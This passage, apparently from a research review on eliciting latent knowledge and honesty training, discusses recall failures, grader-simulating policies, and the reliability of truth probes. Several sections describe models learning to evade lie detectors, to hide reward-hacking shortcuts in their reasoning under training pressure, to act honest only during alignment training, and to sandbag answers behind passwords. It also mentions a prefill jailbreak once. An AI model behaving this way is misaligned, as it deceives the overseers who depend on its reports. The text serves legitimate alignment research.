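One of the facts tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded it, the researchers show the model the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name appears and ask it to continue. In a second version, they end the same passage with a question. The model counts as having encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable responses are right in either version.

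The test of knowledge leaves out the passage. It has four questions, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band, and the model must pass all four. The researchers run it once with thinking switched off and once with the model writing out intermediate text before it answers. A fact can then fall into one of five profiles:

- The model has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it.
- The model has encoded it but can't recall it, even with thinking.
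- The model recalls it directly.
- The model recalls it only with thinking.
- The model has not encoded it but works it out or guesses it with thinking.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, frontier models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while recall failures became a larger share of the remaining errors.

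The failures follow the pattern the recall view predicts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Questions that reverse the order of the original text were also harder, with GPT-5 falling from 82.9% to 74%. For almost every model, reversed questions were no harder than the others when asked in multiple-choice form. A model trained to withhold a fact would probably withhold it in both directions.

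The definitions exaggerate the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of its encoded facts would count as unknown. But GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of encoded facts even on direct questions, so the strict rule can't explain the whole gap. Encoding rates may also be lower for facts from outside Wikipedia, which developers favour as a training source.

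In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 models for entities that appeared exactly once. For rare facts, they report that probes on the models' activations scored 84% and the models' answers scored 54%. These scores come from different kinds of test, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between what the models encode and what they answer.

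Questions about events after the training data ended provide a more useful comparison. With no worked examples in the prompt, probe scores on these questions were 51–64%, compared with 71–83% for material in the training data. This suggests the probes detected more than whether an answer sounded plausible. However, the researchers chose the later questions partly because the models always failed them, which may widen the difference.

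### What brings a lost answer back

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the research for Google, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for thinking had encoded but couldn't directly recall. It recovered only 5–15% of the facts that the models had not encoded, which suggests that thinking doesn't mainly help models guess.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, so the extra computation mattered. The filler contains no facts and no appeal to honesty, so it is unlikely that thinking helps by giving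 the model a chance to reconsider whether to be honest.

Real reasoning helped more than filler, largely because the model wrote down related facts before answering. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the benefit. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

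A much smaller hint, just the first token of the correct answer, can be enough. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models this token and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The first token also gives away information about the answer. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers therefore tested four models on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely candidates. They compared the correct token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. The models continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. This means the models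 recognised something about the right answer, but the excess over chance is modest, and part of the improvement probably comes from the information in the hint.

The model also couldn't use recognition to find the answer unaided. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident in. This helped little, because the model was usually most confident in its own wrong start. Training that rewards a model for saying what it takes to be true would have the same problem, since the model is more confident in the wrong answer.

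A model sometimes answers wrongly even though it gives the right answer substantial probability, because that probability is split among several possible first tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and other possible first tokens of that answer together have about half of the probability, but none has more than 0.244. The model instead picks "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which has a probability of 0.312.

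In instruction-tuned models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found that for 16–47% of wrong answers, the model had put a probability of at least 0.2 on the right answer's possible first tokens. The share rose with model size. These figures overstate how often the model had the answer, because in about 80% of these cases it began with a valid token and then went wrong. For example, it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", and a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence of which Adam the model favoured. Cases like the cathedral, where the model put that much probability on a right first token but began with a wrong one, made up only about 3–10% of all wrong answers.

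### Where withholding remains

Supporters of honesty training can accept these results but reply that the questions were about trivia and logic puzzles, on which models have nothing to withhold. Such questions can show that recall failures are common, but not how often models withhold what they know when the subject is sensitive or the user wants a particular answer. Ren and colleagues found that models contradict their own neutral answers under pressure.

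Even a routine request can have this effect. *Knowing but Not Correcting (2026)* examines requests that contain a false claim, which the model sometimes corrects and sometimes leaves uncorrected while completing the task. The model's internal representations were almost identical in the two cases, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) above 0.99 at every layer. When the model left the claim uncorrected, its early layers gave the claim about 0.6 times as much attention as when it made the correction, while its late layers gave it 2 to 2.3 times as much. The study concludes that the model detects the error but suppresses the correction when it selects a response.

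High similarity alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a small difference in activations can determine the decision. The attention results make the conclusion more plausible. If it is right, an obvious approach to honesty training is to use examples in which the assistant completes the task and also points out the error.

Some methods that help recall can also defeat withholding, so their success doesn't always show why the model left a fact unstated. Sok and colleagues cite earlier research showing that supplying the first few tokens of a compliant reply is enough to bypass a model's safety training. A better first test is to ask for the same fact in a neutral setting, with no hint and no extra thinking. If the right answer then appears consistently, the original situation was suppressing it. If it appears only with a hint or filler text, the problem is more likely recall.

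The mix of causes affects how researchers should judge honesty training. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers about facts it stores: 30 because it withholds them, 50 because recall fails, and 20 because its cut-off between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. Training that ended all withholding would correct 30 answers, a recovered share of only 0.3, and would look weak even though it had done everything it was meant to do. If it also happened to correct the cut-off, the share would rise to 0.5, but 20 of the 50 corrections would have nothing to do with honesty.

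For the other 50 answers, the model needs more time to think or a source to consult. Rewarding it for admitting ignorance might instead make it refuse to answer these questions, including some it could have answered correctly with a little more thinking.

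## The view that honesty training teaches what graders accept

Honesty training rewards a model's answers according to a grader, which can be a person, another model or a list of known answers. The rewards can favour honesty only where the grader can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one. The model may therefore simply learn to give answers the grader accepts. Those will usually be honest when the grader can check them, but on other questions the model may say what the grader would believe, even if it internally represents a different answer.

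People who hold this view and people who think honesty training undoes withholding expect the same improvement on questions that graders can check, but they disagree about questions that graders get wrong. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such questions, so most evidence on this disagreement comes from theory and from experiments in which the grader had a known weakness.

### Two policies that earn the same marks

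The direct translator and the human simulator from ARC's report on latent knowledge can be written as two rules. Asked about some fact Y, given evidence x, they choose their answers as follows:

direct translator: the y with the highest P(Y = y | x)

human simulator: the y with the highest P(E = y | x)

E is the grader's verdict. The model computes both probabilities from its own representation of the world, so a human simulator may represent the truth accurately without reporting it.

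Suppose a model uses data from sensors inside bridges to classify each bridge as safe or unsafe. Inspectors grade its answers using photographs, which show cracks but not corroded cables.

| Bridge | True state | Inspectors' verdict | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Visible cracks | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Hidden corrosion | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |

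If the training set has 700 sound bridges and 300 cracked ones, the inspectors accept all 1,000 answers from either policy. The policies differ only on bridges with hidden corrosion, where the model's knowledge would be most useful. If the training set also includes 20 such bridges and the inspectors call them safe, the direct translator loses 20 marks and the human simulator loses none. The human simulator then earns the higher reward, even though it conceals the corrosion.

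Random mistakes do less damage. If inspectors misjudge one photograph in ten at random, "safe" is still the most likely verdict on a safe bridge, so both policies answer "safe". The policies give different answers only when the model can predict the mistake.

A human simulator's stated answers would differ from its probed answers on exactly these bridges, and more honesty training with the same inspectors wouldn't narrow the gap. To find the gap, though, researchers would need some bridges whose cables an engineer had opened and examined.

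### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of these points. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node stands for a chance event, a decision by the AI system or the system's reward. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when making it.

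In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system can often infer whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine and can't base a reward on it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

The diagram also represents changes in conditions. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", one part of the diagram changes and the rest stays the same. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it adopts the best possible policy after any such change. If its reward depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable system that learns of the jam will stop using the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

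In this framework, a system believes whichever value its own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest but wrong call because the linesmen's information was misleading. A referee who has perfect linesmen but believes somebody has bribed them is also honest when overruling a correct report. In that case, the error comes from the referee's model of the world.

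The positive result is that if the available information always identifies the right answer and the system is capable enough, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that a system can adapt well to every change only if it has learned an accurate causal model. As the system's reward approaches the best possible, its probabilities approach the true ones. The right answer has a true probability of 1, so once the error in the system's probabilities is below one half, it must consider that answer the most likely. Developers can then reward honesty by rewarding correct answers, without reading the system's beliefs.

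Two negative results follow:

- If the grader makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator of the grader.
- If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided it is indifferent between equally capable systems.

To prove the second result, Friedl and colleagues construct two goals, "say what is most likely true" and "match the grader". With a perfect grader, the same answers are best for both goals throughout training. A system whose only goal is to match the grader therefore passes every test, and it answers dishonestly only in cases that the grader would get wrong.

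The word "may" matters because the theorem gives no probability that this will happen. The conclusion also depends heavily on the indifference assumption. Training is defined as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so it follows almost directly that they can't be certain of getting the honest one. Developers might have hoped that a grader with no errors would be enough, and the useful part of the result is that even perfect feedback doesn't solve the problem.

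The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback that doesn't. Their framework also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables. A system with concepts that humans lack would be a harder problem, because it might have no clear way to put an honest answer into human terms.

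### If training favours simple or honest policies

Real training probably isn't equally likely to produce the two policies. Suppose developers have reason to think it is nine times as likely to produce a direct translator as a human simulator. The theorem's assumption then fails, and developers can reasonably expect an honest model, though they can't be certain of getting one. If both policies earn full marks on every example, more examples of the same kind won't change those odds. The odds can change only with examples where the policies give different answers and the grader knows the truth.

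Training may favour honesty because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that a model which already has a clear concept of the intended behaviour will treat graders' mistakes as noise. The paper cites 2023 work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. The strong models did this better when they were first trained further on text related to the task. But they copied other errors, and Harris and colleagues expect models to learn a systematic mistake if a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, captures much of it.

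It is unclear which policy is simpler. A direct translator only has to put into words what the model already represents, while a human simulator must also work out what the grader has noticed. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human opinion and may already predict what people would say about most subjects, so simulating a grader could be easier.

Early evidence on this was discouraging. In 2023, researchers trained reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, from Meta's LLaMA models. They trained each one on one kind of task and tested it on another, across 69 such changes. They measured the share of cases each model judged correctly, counting only those it was capable of judging correctly. The average was 85% for large changes, such as from English to Spanish or from easy problems to hard ones, but only 53%, roughly chance, on tests designed to separate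 following instructions from qualities that usually go with it. Results for truthfulness were similar.

Those models favoured answers that resembled ordinary internet text, including common misconceptions, so they had apparently learned neither direct translation nor the judgment of a careful grader. Later honesty training generalised better. In 2025, training on Wang and colleagues' generic examples nearly doubled the rate of honest answers about unrelated lies. However, the researchers knew the right answers, so a model that simulated a well-informed grader could also have improved.

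Researchers are beginning to measure such biases directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Similar measurements for honesty could replace the indifference assumption with an estimate.

### Training with an imperfect lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the effect of giving graders a fallible lie detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

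The researchers trained the detector, a linear probe, on 5% of the data. They then simulated graders who favoured lies that the detector missed, with an undetected lie scoring 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the study from the research organisation FAR.AI, these graders preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time.

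If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie chosen at random has an average score of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A lie's average score is below the truthful answer's score of 1 whenever t, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the average is −0.1, so lying at random scores worse than telling the truth. Yet some models trained with detectors of about that quality lied in more than 85% of their answers. They had learned to phrase their lies in ways the detector missed, and each of those lies still scored 2.

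The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, how freely the model could explore during training, and the strength of a penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. Some models generated many answers of their own during training and received a score for each, while others learned only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught in training | Deceptive answers afterwards |
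|---|---|---|
| From scores on its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| From scores on its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

Models that learned from fixed pairs had little chance to discover which lies worked, and on average they lied about half as often as the others. The penalty for moving away from the starting model mattered most with a mediocre detector. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty reduced deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. Part of the honesty in these experiments therefore came from the starting model, which had already been trained in honesty, and not from the detector.

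The results with weak detectors fit the view that training teaches models to satisfy their graders. The results with strong detectors are better than that view predicts. Even a detector that catches 95% of lies makes predictable mistakes, so a model that maximized its reward would always find a lie that the detector misses. The trained models did not reach that maximum. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the data, which contained too few undetected lies for the models to learn from.

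It's unclear whether more capable models would behave as well. They may need fewer examples to find the detector's weaknesses, although probes on larger models tend to detect lies more accurately. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size, but their largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about latent knowledge, for two reasons. First, the relevant facts were in the prompt, so the models only had to report them, not recall them. Second, the detector used the original model's activations on each answer, not those of the model being trained. The trained models could therefore evade it only by changing their wording, and the results don't show whether their own activations still revealed the lies. Changing the wording didn't fully hide the lies either, since many undetected lies still got higher detector scores than truthful answers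 did. A stricter cut-off would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

Baum (2026) makes a general form of the incentive argument in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Whenever breaking a rule earns more reward than obeying it, after expected penalties, further training can make a model better at avoiding detection. Baum adds that a model that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. Similarly, a model could be honest only on questions that resemble honesty training.

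### Training pressure on written reasoning

The same incentive can affect what a model writes in its reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that applied the pressure directly to the reasoning, and tracked the model's shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended). In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

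During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. Silent shortcuts would then have increased about fourfold, from 112 to about 459. Openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, a far smaller drop than the one in shortcut-related terms. Counting such terms would therefore have been a poor guide to how often the model disclosed what it was doing.

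In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure is a likely cause of the decline. The run with the pressure was small and not part of any production model. Still, it illustrates a risk for any method that scores what a model discloses, including rewards for confessing to misconduct. If admitting misconduct lowers the model's reward, training can stop the model from admitting it without stopping the misconduct itself.

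### Telling the model who is grading

Harris and colleagues propose using a model's ability to simulate graders. In evaluation-conditioned training, each prompt describes the grader and its weaknesses, and the model learns how the best answer depends on that description. When developers later want honest answers, they describe a grader with no such weaknesses. In the bridge example, training prompts would mention that the inspectors see only photographs, and later prompts would describe inspectors who can examine every cable. A human simulator that predicted those inspectors' verdict would have to report the corrosion.

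They tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. If the user is wrong, the model receives a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how easily the grader was swayed. They then tested the model with a label corresponding to s = 0, which it had never seen.

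| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate (agreement with wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| No label | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Labels in random order | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 73.8% | 21.6% |

Since the sums were easy, the original model's errors probably came from deference rather than ignorance. Training with correct labels made it state more of what it could already work out, and the comparison with shuffled labels shows that the extra text alone didn't cause this. However, the averages don't show how much the runs differed. Six of the nine learned to follow the label, while the other three remained sycophantic.

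A second experiment used responses to political questions, each written with a progressive or conservative slant. A model trained on these responses with correct labels, and then given the label "unbiased", was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model scored 82.0% with the same instruction, so labels recovered just under half of the even-handedness lost through training on slanted data. The automated grader and the model that wrote the training responses came from the same family, which may have affected the scores.

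In both tests, a grader could have checked what the model had to report. In the arithmetic task, some training prompts described a fairly strict grader, with s below 1, and on those prompts the honest answer already received a higher reward than agreement. The test label only extended a pattern that the model had learned from the reward.

For latent knowledge, the description of a perfect grader would go beyond anything developers can reward. The model might take it to mean a grader who knows everything the model represents, or a very careful human expert, and both interpretations would fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues' theorem would then apply to the description itself. In the bridge example, the model would still call a corroded bridge safe if it expected even the most careful expert to miss the damage.

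## Whether probe readouts measure what a model knows

All three views include predictions about the gap between a model's stated answers and a probe's readouts, but the gap only matters if the probe's score reflects what the model knows. A probe can reach high accuracy by using anything in the activations that tends to accompany truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. It may also detect information that the model computes but never uses when it answers.

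### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels might learn to predict what people believe, including their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by training a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that the correct answer to a clear yes-no question can't be both yes and no.

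They write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both versions. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they treat the "No" versions the same way, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then adjust a linear probe to minimise the average of this loss:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

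Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's scores for the two versions. The first term is small when the scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For "Are cats mammals?", scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Scores of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0, but so do scores of 0 and 1, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

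Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. Correcting the models' bias towards one answer raised the accuracy of their own answers to 67.2%, so that bias accounted for about half of the method's advantage. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead the models to continue the pattern. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). We would expect this if the probe reads knowledge that the prompt can't change. But the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so the result depends largely on UnifiedQA.

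### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels but kept the statements very simple, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction:

w = average(true) − average(false)

In the 13B and 70B versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two kinds of statements have little in common except that they can be true or false.

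True sentences are usually also more probable as text, so researchers looked for cases where this reverses. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in sets like these, so plausibility can't explain everything that the truth probes detect. But because all the statements were uncontroversial, the experiment can't show whether the probes detect what is true or what is commonly believed.

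Models may also learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a tiny model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so recognising a false statement helped predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones linearly.

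### "Quirky" models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes the experiment closest to the problem of latent knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, a model in Bob's context accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

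They trained probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. The training examples leave open whether a probe learns to detect the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because in Alice's contexts the two are the same. Bob's contexts separate them. The researchers measured the result as a share of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts:

recovered share = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

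The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

This is good evidence that a probe can read the right answer while the model states a wrong one. However, probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The setting also favours probes, because each model still has to compute right answers for Alice. A model that never had to give right answers might not keep them so accessible. In three of the datasets, the prompt is a question about what Bob thinks, so a wrong answer might be an accurate report of Bob's opinion.

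### What else a probe can detect

Negating statements is a simple way to test whether a probe detects truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier set of supervised probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes on the last layer were 82.6% accurate on statements about scientific facts, but only 40.8% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

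A probe would fail in this way if it partly detected whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence also contains "not". Marks and Tegmark reduced the problem by training on statements together with their opposites, which cancels out such features. Levinstein and Herrmann also used layers near the end of the model, where Mallen and colleagues later found that probes generalise less reliably. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against those particular probes than against probing in general, but it also shows that 83% accuracy on ordinary statements is weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

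Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that probes trained without labels may find whichever feature is most prominent, whether or not it is knowledge. Suppose each prompt includes a character's opinion, which is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest. A probe that gives 1 to the version that agrees with the character and 0 to the other would score exactly zero on the loss above, even if the character were wrong half the time. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

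Results from the quirky models partly support this worry. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when fitted to all the examples. The method needs no labels, so more data should have helped it.

### One truth signal or several

If models have a single representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks that need different skills. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several distinct ways.

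Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduced the failure in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* and then tried to overcome it. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate there but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. When they trained probes on 41 datasets instead, accuracy on types of task missing from the training data rose to about 70%. The same model was 65% accurate when asked whether each answer was correct. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

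These results favour a shared signal, but the probes' advantage over asking the model varied from 1 point in one model to 18 in another. The probes may also have learned differences in style, because GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, while the right ones came from the datasets.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found newer, contrary evidence in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They calculated separate correctness directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA in five small models. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.17, where 1 would mean identical. On a sentence-completion task, choosing answers with the science direction scored 11 to 27 points lower than choosing them by the models' ordinary output probabilities.

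But a direction can transfer to another subject even if it is nearly perpendicular to that subject's own direction. In one Qwen model, the science direction had a similarity below 0.16 to the biology direction and still improved accuracy in biology by 20 points. A fairly general probe is also possible. If three directions are exactly perpendicular, a probe that points midway between them has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each. Training on many tasks could produce such a probe even if the model had no single concept of truth. It would be useful on familiar kinds of question, but researchers couldn't assume that it works on a new kind.

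### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning it helps determine what the model writes. Each standard is a matter of degree. The table applies them to a probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons in the 70B model.

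| Standard | Evidence for this probe |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. |
| Coherence | "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along the same direction. This doesn't ensure that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. |
| Uniformity | It transfers from numbers to Spanish words, but both sets contain short, uncontroversial statements. |
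| Use | Adding the direction to the activations for false statements moved the model's verdict 66% of the way to its usual verdict on true ones. |

The probe does well on accuracy and reasonably well on use, but the evidence on coherence and uniformity is limited. The evidence on use comes only from prompts in which the model labels statements TRUE or FALSE. In Ghosh's persona experiments, removing the truth directions barely changed the models' output, which suggests that the model may rely on something else when it writes ordinary answers.

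### Baselines a probe has to beat

Control tasks and comparisons with random probes help rule out simpler explanations for a high probe score. A control task measures how well a probe can learn labels that are unrelated to truth. For example, researchers could toss a coin for each city, label every statement about that city with the result, and train the usual kind of probe to predict the label. If it succeeds on new statements about the same cities, this kind of probe can memorise cities, and its accuracy on truth may partly reflect that ability. Even a probe with random weights can score well if researchers look at labelled data before choosing which end of its scale means "true", so Mallen and colleagues compared their probes with ten million random ones.

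Researchers also need to know how well a classifier does using only the text of the answers, and how well the model's output probabilities do (for yes-no questions, the logit margin). *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both for a probe inspired by a forensic test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The probe scores each option in a multiple-choice question by how far the model's activations for that option lie along the average difference between correct and incorrect options. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing questions on which a model hides an answer it knows from questions it can't answer.

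| Model | Activations | Answer text | Output behaviour | Activations and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger phrase | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Answers correctly only when given a password | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts its internal processing | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The activations contain information that the text alone doesn't provide. They have a much smaller advantage over output behaviour, and none in the last model, although combining activations with output behaviour still helps.

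Dingeto also shows that a probe can score well without detecting what the model knows. When a model lies about a question with two options, the right answer is always the one it doesn't give, so a probe can find the right answer by detecting what the model is about to say and choosing the other option. One such probe scored 0.985. When Dingeto fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, where this method no longer works, its score fell to chance. The probe for multiple-choice questions passed the same test.

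### Why labelled lies are hard to obtain

To detect lies and not just false statements, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field doesn't yet have suitable examples of strategic deception.

A deceptive act may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any theory of what they think, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To test this, researchers have to vary what the other party believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which takes far more work than labelling a transcript.

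Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, but the model may treat the scenario as a request to play a role. A probe trained on these examples might detect acting rather than deception. Prompts can also change what a model believes, at least for the length of a conversation, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere could be sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, such as using the model's written reasoning to label lies or building model organisms, but expect most of them to run into similar difficulties. One option is to detect statements the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. That is enough for studying latent knowledge, so reflexes and role-play matter less here than they do for detecting schemes. It is still a serious problem that a prompt may have changed the model's beliefs, because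 there may then be no gap between what the model says and what it believes.

Model organisms with verified beliefs are a partial solution. Cooney and colleagues found that every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, also found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so a truth probe has no falsehood to detect.

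### Which detectors generalise

In August 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a retrospective on Aletheia's Quest, a competition in which 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers defined a lie much as Ren and colleagues do, as a statement that contradicts the model's neutral answers.

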